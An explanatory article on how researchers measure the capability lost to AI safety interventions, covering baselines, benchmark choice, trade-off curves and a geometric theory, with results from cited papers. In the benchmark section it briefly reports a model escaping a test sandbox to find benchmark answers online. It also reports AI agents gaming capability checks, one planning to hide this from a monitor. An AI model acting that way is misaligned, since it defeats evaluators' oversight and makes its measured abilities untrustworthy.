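# How to measure the capability lost to AI safety interventions

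## What counts as capability lost to a safety intervention?

A safety intervention is any change developers make to an AI system to reduce harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, removing hazardous text from its training data, or placing a filter between the model and its users. Such a change can make the system less useful, a loss researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. To measure it, they compare the changed system with a baseline, usually the same model before the intervention, though they disagree about which baseline is fair.

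### Where safety enters the making of a model

Most of the measurements concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make them in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. Nearly all of the model's knowledge of chemistry, French or Python comes from this stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a small modern model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a closing phase called midtraining.

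A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, since it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into something people can use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out a three-step recipe. The model first learned to imitate answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model produced its own answers, and an algorithm adjusted it towards those that the reward model scored highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of reward that developers have added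 since, in which a simple program checks whether an answer is right, for example to a mathematics problem. Much of the training of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, now uses this kind of reward.

Developers can apply safety interventions at four points, starting with the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of theirs, mostly text about AI, and trained one model without the flagged text. For another model, they added invented documents about AI systems that behave well. In post-training, developers can train the model on examples of declining dangerous requests. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations for imitation training, of which 150,000 were safety examples. Developers can also write a system prompt, which gives the model instructions to read before every conversation without changing its parameters.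 Finally, they can add a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as questions about reading passages, scored against reference answers. A refusal is a response that declines a request, and an over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. When no simple rule can score an answer, researchers often use a judge model, which is a language model that grades other models' answers. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it gives answers with 80% confidence.

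### The origin of the alignment tax

The term *alignment tax* was in use before anyone measured it. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between a system that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply as competent as possible.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured how an early kind of system prompt affected capability by running the same tests with and without it. The prompt was about 4,600 words of invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters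 did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting text, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, though formatting details changed the score by much more than the prompt did. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarises other early work in which RLHF showed a similar split by size, reducing the performance of models below about 10 billion parameters and giving larger ones an "alignment bonus".

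Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI then reported the losses that made the term familiar. They applied RLHF to GPT-3, a pretrained model with up to 175 billion parameters, and its scores fell on several public benchmarks. They recovered much of the loss by mixing in updates that preserved the model's ability to predict its pretraining text. They named the resulting models InstructGPT. The scores below are for the largest model, with a few solved examples in each prompt where the benchmark allowed it. Each benchmark has its own scoring rule, and higher is better.

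| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

These older results come from models far less capable than today's. Both experiments measured the capability lost in turning a text predictor into an assistant, which differs from what people now tend to mean by a safety tax. Askell and colleagues' prompt contained no example of an assistant declining a harmful request, and InstructGPT mostly followed harmful instructions because OpenAI had not yet trained it to refuse them. The benchmark losses also came with a large gain in usefulness. Contractors who compared answers to real customers'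 prompts clearly preferred the RLHF model to GPT-3, even in the version that had lost almost 18 points on SQuAD.

### The usual definition

The common definition is a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D)$$

where $D$ is a set of benchmarks, $\Phi$ is the score on it, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the parameters before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for the parameters after it.

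Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. The model answers 400 correctly before the intervention and 385 after it, so its score drops from 80% to 77% and the tax is 3 percentage points, or 3.75% of the original score. If it had answered 410 correctly afterwards, the tax would be minus 2 points, a bonus. The tax is a net figure. A drop of 15 correct answers could mean that the model lost 15 and gained none, or that it lost 40 and gained 25. In the second case, someone who relied on those 40 is worse off than the 3 points suggest.

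Papers vary the formula, which affects how their figures compare. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts only lost reasoning ability as safety tax and treats any improvement as zero tax, where Sun and colleagues' formula would give a negative number. Canale asks how much capability a model loses in reaching a fixed level of safety. This question is harder to answer but more useful, because two methods that each lower capability by 3 points are not equally good if one halves the rate of harmful answers and the other cuts it by a tenth.

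An average over benchmarks can also hide large losses on particular tasks. Tice and colleagues tested their models on seven benchmarks after post-training. The model trained on invented documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining averaged 45%, against 49% for the baseline. It matched the baseline at following instructions, but scored 74% against the baseline's 85% on a set of easy science questions, and 55% against 66% on everyday physical reasoning. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found an even wider spread with one method of preference training, which changed the score on an extraction task by no more than 5 points but severely degraded performance on another task.

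A lower benchmark score is only one kind of loss from a safety intervention. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page also counts developers' time and extra computing power as part of the tax. In the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, separates the tax into lost performance, the expense of developing the safer model, and the delay before release. Leike also proposes a way to convert lost performance into money. If the safer model matches the old one only when it writes two answers and keeps the better, it needs twice the computing power, which makes a tax of 100%. Reducing one kind of loss can increase another. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into RLHF, they recovered benchmark points, but training took twice as long at the setting they chose. The added computation was still small, since the RLHF run for the largest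 model used less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

### A model that cannot and a model that will not

After a safety intervention, a model can miss a question because it has lost the ability to answer, or because it has the ability but does not use it. Most benchmarks score both failures as zero, although they need different fixes. Training the model to refuse more selectively may fix the second problem, while a lost skill needs new training.

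*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests rough tests for telling suppression from forgetting. If a carefully worded prompt or a few solved examples bring the ability back, training had suppressed it. If the model has become much worse at predicting ordinary pretraining text, it has forgotten. The guide uses "alignment tax" only for suppression, whereas Sun and colleagues treat forgetting as one important cause of the tax. The wider usage suits measurement better because the user doesn't get the answer in either case.

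Ouyang and colleagues' scores allow a crude version of the test with solved examples. On SQuAD, the model whose RLHF training included no pretraining text trailed GPT-3 by 20.6 points without solved examples in the prompt and by 17.8 with them, so the examples recovered little. On DROP, the examples nearly halved the gap, from 14.5 points to 7.5. One intervention on one model may well have produced both kinds of loss.

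A model that refuses a task often still has the ability to do it. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) made versions of four open models without their safety training by removing from each model's parameters the single direction most closely associated with refusing. This leaves most other capabilities in place. It is less certain that safety training in general changes behaviour without changing the underlying knowledge. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) class that as a hypothesis about particular models and methods.

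In an awkward middle case, the model complies but gives a less helpful answer. Yoon and colleagues gave harmless requests that sound sensitive to versions of each model with and without safety training, and had a judge model pick the more helpful answer. Refusals explained only part of the loss. When both versions complied, a count of refusals would show no loss, but the judge still often preferred the version without safety training, most commonly because its answer had more usable detail or covered more ground.

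### Intended and collateral loss

Some safety interventions are meant to remove a capability. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which strict filtering of pretraining data left models with very little knowledge of chosen technical topics. If a developer filters out instructions for growing dangerous viruses, the filter has worked when the model fails a test on growing them. The alignment tax should include only collateral losses, such as the model no longer being able to help a student with an ordinary question about vaccines. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question will overstate the tax. Yoon and colleagues avoid this by counting loss only on harmless requests, where a full answer is both safe and expected.

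Intended losses are not always easy to tell apart from collateral ones. Ouyang and colleagues point out that whether an output is harmful depends on where it is used. For example, someone building a filter for toxic text may need a model to write toxic examples. Losing the same answer can therefore be an intended loss for one user and a collateral loss for another. A developer who decides which losses were intended only after seeing the scores can make almost any collateral loss look small, so developers should list, before testing, the skills they intend to remove.

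### The model and the product around it

A safety intervention can make a product worse for its users without changing the model's parameters. Suppose a company adds a classifier to a finished model. A researcher who benchmarks the model alone will measure no loss, but a user of the product may find a harmless request blocked, or get an answer from a fallback, a weaker model to which the company sends flagged requests. Sun and colleagues note that external safety guards always add some delay, so even requests that pass can take longer.

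Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that made some legitimate uses harder. Leike counts this as a performance tax because the product did worse at those uses than it could have. Two rivals with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, were more widely adopted, but they also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not have been the reason.

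The same intervention can be made through the prompt or through the model's parameters. Askell and colleagues first supplied their long prompt with each request, which left less room for the user's text. They then trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there, which freed that space. Contractors preferred the version with the real prompt about 53% of the time.

### Why the number matters

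Developers adopt safety methods more readily when the capability loss, or "tax", is small. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted, and Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch to a less careful rival. At one extreme, which the LessWrong page calls "No Tax", making a system safe doesn't reduce its capability, so nobody has a reason to release the unsafe version. Most real methods do reduce capability, and the measured loss affects whether anyone uses them.

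The people who measure the capability lost to a safety method are often the people who proposed it, so they have a reason to hope the loss is small. Tice and colleagues describe their loss of 2 to 4 points as a minimal tax, but the seven scores they report for their worst-affected model average about 4.6 points below the baseline, a drop of about a tenth. They also acknowledge that they could not repeat training runs to learn how much scores vary by chance, because each model took roughly 20,000 hours of processor time to train. The true loss could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one.

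Understating the capability loss leads users to expect better help than they get, and overstating it gives developers a reason to leave out a useful safeguard. Someone who looked only at the 18-point drop on SQuAD in 2022 might have given up on RLHF, even though contractors preferred the models it produced and a change to the training recipe recovered most of the lost points.

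## What should the safer model be compared with?

To measure how much capability a model lost to safety training, evaluators have to choose a baseline model to compare it with. The four main candidates are the pretrained model, the model just before safety training, a "helpful-only" version that had the rest of post-training but was never trained to refuse, and a model trained on other data with the same computing power. The difference from each baseline includes something besides safety, so the same safer model can show a loss against one baseline and a gain against another.

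### Before post-training or before safety training

Comparing the safer model with the pretrained one measures the effect of all post-training, including the instruction tuning that makes a model usable. Suppose a pretrained model scores 30% on a test of following instructions, instruction tuning raises the score to 67%, and safety training then lowers it to 57%. The safer model scores 27 points higher than the pretrained model, which hides the 10 points lost to safety training. The 30% is invented, but the other two figures are roughly what Sun and colleagues measured on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The comparison can also overstate the loss. GPT-3 lost points on SQuAD when it was trained to be an assistant, so comparing a later, safer version with GPT-3 would wrongly attribute that loss to safety training.

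Sun and colleagues define the tax against the pretrained model, but their experiments use the "Instruct" versions of Llama and Qwen2.5 7B, which their makers had already post-trained. This avoids counting the gains from instruction tuning. However, the Instruct models had already received some safety training. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, the Llama model scored 57 out of 100 before the new training and 97 after it. The 10 points therefore measure the capability lost to the extra safety training and leave out any lost to the original safety training.

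A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before safety training raises a different problem, since almost any further training can make a model forget things. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, for example, reports uneven losses from preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. The 549 pairs of answers were about company filings, and the better answers were more detailed or called the right software tool. None of the training concerned safety or refusals. Over eight runs, accuracy fell most on sorting queries into five categories, by an average of 30 points. If the pairs had been about refusing harmful requests and had caused the same drop, a comparison with the earlier checkpoint would have recorded a safety tax of 30 points on that task.

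Often there is no checkpoint of the model that is complete except for safety. Tice and colleagues mixed their safety examples in with all the other training examples, so they never had such a checkpoint.

### A version trained only to be helpful

A helpful-only model is probably closest to the comparison most people have in mind when they ask how much capability safety interventions remove, because it is the same assistant without the refusals. Such models are hard to get outside the companies that make them. Yoon and colleagues point out that developers keep their safety data private, so an outsider who trains a counterpart can't be sure that the missing data is its only difference from the released model.

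Their workaround is to delete the refusal direction from a model's parameters, which needs no training data but works only on open models. This method probably understates the capability lost to safety training. Deleting the refusal direction doesn't restore knowledge the model lost during that training, so both versions lack it and comparing them doesn't reveal the loss. If the deletion also damages some other skill, the baseline gets worse and the measured loss is even smaller.

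To check the workaround, Yoon and colleagues trained a matched pair from the pretrained Qwen3 8B. Both models learned from the same 60,000 instructions in several languages. One was then trained on 20,000 English safety examples, and the other on 20,000 additional ordinary instructions. In English, a judge model preferred the answer from the model without safety training in 57.9% of comparisons, close to the 57.4% that the deletion method gave on the larger Qwen3 32B. In Chinese, the matched pair gave 41.5% and the deletion method 55.6%. Yoon and colleagues attribute this difference to heavy safety training in Chinese by the maker of the released model, which their recipe did not copy. That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the model's size changed along with the baseline.

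### The same computing power on other data

Safety examples take up training time that a developer could have used for other data. A compute-matched baseline gets the same amount of training as the safer model, with other data in place of the safety examples. Further training of any kind can cause forgetting, but this then affects both models, so the difference between them comes from the choice of data.

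Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used this design at OpenAI. They gave two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning. One copy trained only on OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of the mixture with invented conversations in which the model earned reward for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. The second copy did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health advice, by 9.1 points on average over all 53. It also did at least as well on every capability test they reported:

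| Benchmark | Standard training | With 5% beneficial-trait data | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

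This is good evidence against a large loss on these skills, but weaker evidence for a gain. The software engineering score was 7 points higher when conversations about honesty and caution replaced a twentieth of the data. That is a surprising gain, and part of it may be due to chance differences between the two training runs. The error bars in the paper's charts reflect variation across test samples, not how much a score would change if OpenAI repeated the training. The benchmarks also don't measure refusals in everyday chats, which rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, a change users would notice.

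Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it only for general helpfulness. On ten alignment and health tests, it showed no significant improvement over standard training, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. So the reward, and not just the subject matter, produced the change. They used a weaker baseline in one experiment, where they trained models to give bad medical advice. Afterward, the beneficial-trait model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 and the comparison model's by 0.36. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have made the beneficial-trait model harder to corrupt.

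The capability loss measured in a compute-matched comparison also depends on which data the safety examples displaced. The loss will look close to zero if they replaced the thousandth batch of similar mathematics problems, but large if they replaced scarce, valuable data. The comparison measures the capability the model would have gained from the displaced data, so the result is specific to a particular training mixture.

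The alignment pretraining study by Tice and colleagues comes close to matching compute. The models with invented documents about well-behaved AI saw about 1% more text than the baseline. When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI, they repeated other text to keep the total the same. Average scores over seven benchmarks, after identical post-training, were:

| Model | Average | MMLU (general knowledge) | Easy science questions | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
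|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49 | 53 | 85 | 35 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 48 | 53 | 83 | 35 |
| Invented documents throughout pretraining | 45 | 51 | 74 | 30 |
| Invented documents in midtraining only | 47 | 47 | 83 | 37 |
| Invented documents in a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 47 | 83 | 36 |

Adding the documents at the end rather than throughout roughly halved the average capability loss and nearly removed it for science questions, but general knowledge scores fell by 6 points instead of 2. It also kept most of the safety benefit. When asked how an AI should act in a high-stakes situation, the post-trained model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time with the documents added at the end and 13.2% with them throughout.

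The baseline's scores may be inflated here. Tice and colleagues note that the makers of their pretraining data had tuned it heavily on four of the seven benchmarks, including the three shown above. Adding almost any other text to that data could lower those scores. A better control would add the same amount of invented text on an unrelated subject. The model that Tice and colleagues trained on invented documents about misbehaving AI comes close.

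Sometimes the baseline is itself the product of a safety intervention. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Their interventions, which included rewriting harmful text to explain the danger and adding examples of refusals, began at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. The average capability score was 37.2% with interventions from the start and 36.1% without them, so there was no obvious loss. But the model without interventions had trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. If filtering reduces capability, every model in the comparison lost some, except perhaps the one with interventions from the start, and the comparison can't measure that loss. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, hint at such a loss. The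 model with interventions from the start scored 12.7%, while the one trained only on filtered text scored 6.0%, possibly because the rewritten documents kept facts that the filter removed.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two models with the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training. They differed only in the style of that training. One was trained to refuse, and the other to help as much as it safely could. The comparison shows which style reduces capability less, but not how much either reduces it compared with no safety training.

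The right baseline therefore depends on the decision. A developer choosing what to put in a training mixture needs a compute-matched model, while someone asking what users lose when an assistant refuses requests needs a helpful-only model. For most published figures, the best available baseline is the checkpoint before safety training, but this comparison also attributes to safety training any forgetting that further training would have caused anyway.

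### Why two points are too few

Even with a good baseline, a single before-and-after comparison measures a method at only one strength. More safety data or longer training would have given a different capability loss. A curve of capability against safety shows how much capability is lost at each level of safety, and lets people compare two methods at equal safety. The best achievable curve is the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which safety cannot rise without capability falling.

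Sun and colleagues' results show how comparing two points can mislead. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for safety in two stages and tried several ways to limit the loss of capability. One was merging, which averages the parameters of the models from before and after safety training. Another was mixing general examples into the safety data. Their own method, gradient projection, uses a few hundred general examples to estimate which parameter changes would disturb general skills, and removes those changes from each safety update.

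The last column in the table gives a reference point that requires no new technique. A company could send each request at random to either the old model or the safer one, and by varying the proportions, it could reach any average on the straight line between their scores. The column shows the instruction-following score on that line at the same level of safety.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety (StrongReject) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Random mix at the same safety |
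|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 56.6 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| After safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| With merging | 83.3 | 62.1 | 52.5 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| With gradient projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 46.2 |

Merging loses the least capability, 5 points compared with almost 10 for gradient projection, but the model with gradient projection is considerably safer. Merging beats the random mix by 9.7 points and gradient projection beats it by 11.4, so on these two tests they do about equally well for their different levels of safety. With only one setting of each, we can't tell which would be more capable at a safety score of, say, 90. Mixing in general data beats the random mix by only 2.5 points, so most of the capability it recovers comes from making the model less safe.

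Merging makes a curve cheap to draw. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, took OpenLLaMA 3B, an open model that is tiny by today's standards, tuned it to follow instructions, and then applied RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before RLHF and $\theta$ for those after it, the merged model has parameters

$$(1-w)\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta$$

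where $w$ runs from 0 (the old model) to 1 (the new one). Each value of $w$ gives a new model without further training, so a researcher can test ten values and plot ten points. Lin and colleagues compared the resulting curve with those from other remedies, such as stopping RLHF early or penalising large changes to the parameters. Merging gave the best trade-off in almost every case. Researchers have since used it to repair calibration too.

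Their training records also show that the measured loss depends on when training stops. As RLHF went on, the reward kept rising while translation and reading comprehension kept falling, but scores on common-sense questions rose before they fell. Someone who tested common sense before the scores fell could have reported a gain.

Lin and colleagues then let $w$ differ between three groups of layers, the successive steps in which the network processes text. On Zephyr 7B, another open model, this raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. A GPT-4 judge also preferred the model's answers to a reference model's more often, with the share rising from 8.1% to 9.3%. When a change improves both sides of the trade-off, the original model was not on the Pareto frontier, and at least part of its measured tax was avoidable.

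### A geometric theory of the trade-off

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a formula for the shape of the frontier. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is reading as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and a capability, such as arithmetic, to another. Safety training pushes the point some distance in some direction. The frontier is

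$$\Delta S = \Delta C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta C^2}$$

where

- $\Delta S$ is the gain in safety, meaning how far the push moves the point along the safety direction;
- $\Delta C$ is the change in capability, meaning how far it moves the point along the capability direction, with a negative number for a loss;
- $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions;
- $B$ is the budget, the greatest length the push can have. It stands for the penalty that developers often use in RLHF to keep a model close to where it started.

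The formula follows from splitting the push into a part along the capability direction and a part at right angles to it. The first part has length $\Delta C$, so by Pythagoras the second has length at most $\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta C^2}$. The safety direction has components $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$ along these two directions, so multiplying each part of the push by the matching component and adding the results gives the largest possible gain in safety.

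Suppose that $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 120°$, so the two directions point partly against each other. Then $\cos\alpha = -0.5$ and $\sin\alpha \approx 0.87$, and the formula gives:

| Change in capability | Greatest gain in safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| −0.10 | 0.91 |
| −0.25 | 0.96 |
| −0.50 | 1.00 |

The first 0.87 of safety comes with no loss of capability, and the last 0.13 reduces capability by 0.5. A researcher who tested only the safest model would report half a unit of capability lost per unit of safety, and would miss that most of the safety was available without any loss.

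Young summarises the conflict with a "tax rate", which for a single capability is $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$. It runs from 0, when safety and capability are at right angles, to 1, when, according to Young, any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the tax rate can't distinguish a conflict from a mutual benefit. The rate is 0.25 at both 120° and 60°, but at 60° the directions point partly the same way, and the push that gives the full 1.00 of safety *raises* capability by 0.5.

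Young makes the same mistake in describing the extreme case, calling an angle near 0° the "entangled" regime, in which gaining a unit of safety means losing about a unit of capability. But at 0° the formula reduces to $\Delta S = \Delta C$, so safety and capability rise together. The one-for-one conflict occurs at 180°, where $\Delta S = -\Delta C$. Elsewhere Young allows for a "negative tax", in which improving a capability also helps safety, so this objection does not undermine the frontier itself. Anyone using the theory should keep the cosine and its sign, and not rely on the tax rate.

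The theory needs safety to behave like a direction, and the evidence that it does so in real models is mixed. Refusal seems to behave roughly this way, since Yoon and colleagues could delete one direction and leave most other skills intact. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied safety more broadly in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* and found no separate set of directions for it in five small open models. They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved each model's parameters. They then trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers and removed the part of the update that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. Young's theory allows for overlap, so this result does not refute it, but it does make a single angle look like a crude description.

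Young acknowledges that the theory also covers only small pushes, and merging offers a rough check on whether safety training stays within that range. Merging makes the push smaller without changing its direction, so in Young's account merged models should fall on a straight line between the old model and the new one. Sun and colleagues report six cases of merging a safety-trained model with its predecessor. On the two tests in the table above, the merged model did better than the straight line in five of the six, by as much as 9.7 points. This is consistent with ordinary safety training moving a model too far for the simple formula to hold, but it is only suggestive, because benchmark scores need not change in proportion to the push.

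Young shows that the theory is consistent with several earlier findings, including reports that safety training hurts reasoning more than other skills, but does not count these as evidence because many other theories would fit them equally well. A real test would be to measure the angles before safety training, use them to predict which skills will suffer most, and check the predictions after training. Young also predicts that losses in skills such as arithmetic and translation will shrink in larger models, where unrelated features have more room to stay apart. Young expects losses in chemistry and persuasive writing to level off above zero, because the dangerous and useful versions of those skills draw on the same knowledge. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* notes that its uneven losses could reflect this geometry, but it could not test the idea because it covered only three tasks and measured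 no angles.

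## Which benchmarks reveal a loss?

A benchmark can reveal a capability loss only if its score falls when the skill does. The baseline model has to score well above chance, so that its score has room to fall, and it must not have memorized the answers. The tasks also have to depend on whatever the intervention changed. Multiple-choice tests are popular and easy to run, but they often meet these conditions poorly, so a developer who relies on them can measure almost no loss in a model that has become clearly worse.

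### Room to fall

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25% by guessing. If the baseline scores 27%, the score can drop by only about 2 points, however much damage the intervention does. Guessing also shrinks the measured loss in models that score well. If a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

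$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.25 + 0.75k$$

so when $k$ falls by 8 points, the score falls by only 6.

A test can also be too easy to reveal a loss. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when strong models all score near the top. A model can then lose a good deal of skill and still answer most of the questions correctly. NIST, the US standards agency, compared seven models from 2025. All seven scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. On SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs, their scores ranged from 25.4% to 66.7%. DeepSeek R1 trailed Claude Opus 4 by less than 3 points on MMLU-Pro and by 41 on SWE-Bench Verified. NIST compared different models, not one model before and after safety training, but MMLU-Pro barely separates them, so it would probably miss a moderate loss of programming skill.

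Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). They accepted a safety benchmark only if the model scored above 5% and below 90% on it before this training, which left room for safety to improve. A capability benchmark needs similar limits to leave room for scores to fall. The model should score well above chance before the safety intervention, and enough of the questions should be hard for it that a weaker model would start to miss them.

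### Leaked answers

Benchmark questions and answers circulate online, so a model may learn them during training or look them up during the test. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test sandbox in August to find a benchmark's answers online. Leaked answers can make the capability lost to safety training look smaller or larger than it is. A model that remembers the answers to a mathematics test may keep its score even though safety training has weakened its mathematics. If the training makes it forget those answers, its score drops even if it solves new problems as well as before.

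Practising for the test has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on three capability benchmarks, which gave their agents a reason to protect those scores. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 10 of these the agent had written training data that copied a benchmark's format. One agent planned to describe its data as generic to hide its resemblance to IFEval, a test of instruction following, from a monitor. None of the ten methods reached the top three. A developer under commercial pressure could also train a model on data that resembles a benchmark without meaning to. Using unpublished questions, or questions written after the model's training ended, reduces the risk.

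### Why a multiple-choice score can stay flat

Even without leaks, a multiple-choice score can hold steady while other skills decline, because the model usually doesn't have to write an answer. In the standard MMLU procedure, the evaluator gives the model a question with four lettered options and checks which letter it rates most likely to come next. The model doesn't have to plan, keep to a format or finish a calculation, and it can't refuse. Chen and colleagues also presented the questions as raw text, without the markers that normally show a model it is talking to a user. Safety training mostly concerns conversations, so raw text probably tests the model where the training has changed it least.

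Their results fit this explanation. With the best method for each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, MMLU scores stayed flat or rose in eight cases, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did so in seven. IFEval scores fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error for a test of 200 prompts, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can only rule out a collapse. However, scores would be unlikely to fall in all ten cases by chance.

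Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, has produced the same pattern. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), most of the drop in earlier skills came from tests where the model writes its answer, such as code, mathematics and instruction following. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives shorter answers as one reason. After Qwen3 4B had learned a new task, its average answer on IFEval shrank from 1,721 characters to 572. A model that now writes short answers will fail an instruction to write at least 300 words, but it can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly.

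Small errors also build up in written answers. If a problem takes five steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong, a model that gets each step right 96% of the time solves $0.96^5$, or about 82%, of the problems. At 92% per step it solves about 66%, so a loss of 4 points per step becomes a loss of 16 points on the benchmark.

### One model, two very different losses

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, measured almost exactly this drop in Qwen2.5 7B. They trained it and Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a collection of ranked answers meant to teach helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Safety was therefore only part of what the models learned. Their method then lets a user adjust the strength of this training afterwards. At each step in writing an answer, a model scores every possible next token, and the method blends the scores from before and after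 the preference training:

$$\text{softmax}\left[(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,h_{\text{after}}\right]$$

where $h$ stands for the scores and softmax turns them into probabilities. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as it did before the preference training, and at $\lambda = 1$ it behaves as trained. Higher values exaggerate whatever the training changed.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: TruthfulQA | Llama: MMLU | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: TruthfulQA |
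|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.4 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 59.8 | 57.0 | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 70.8 | 77.8 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 54.8 |
| 1.0 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 58.4 | 59.9 | 60.7 | 56.9 |
| 1.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 60.0 |
| 2.0 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 61.1 |

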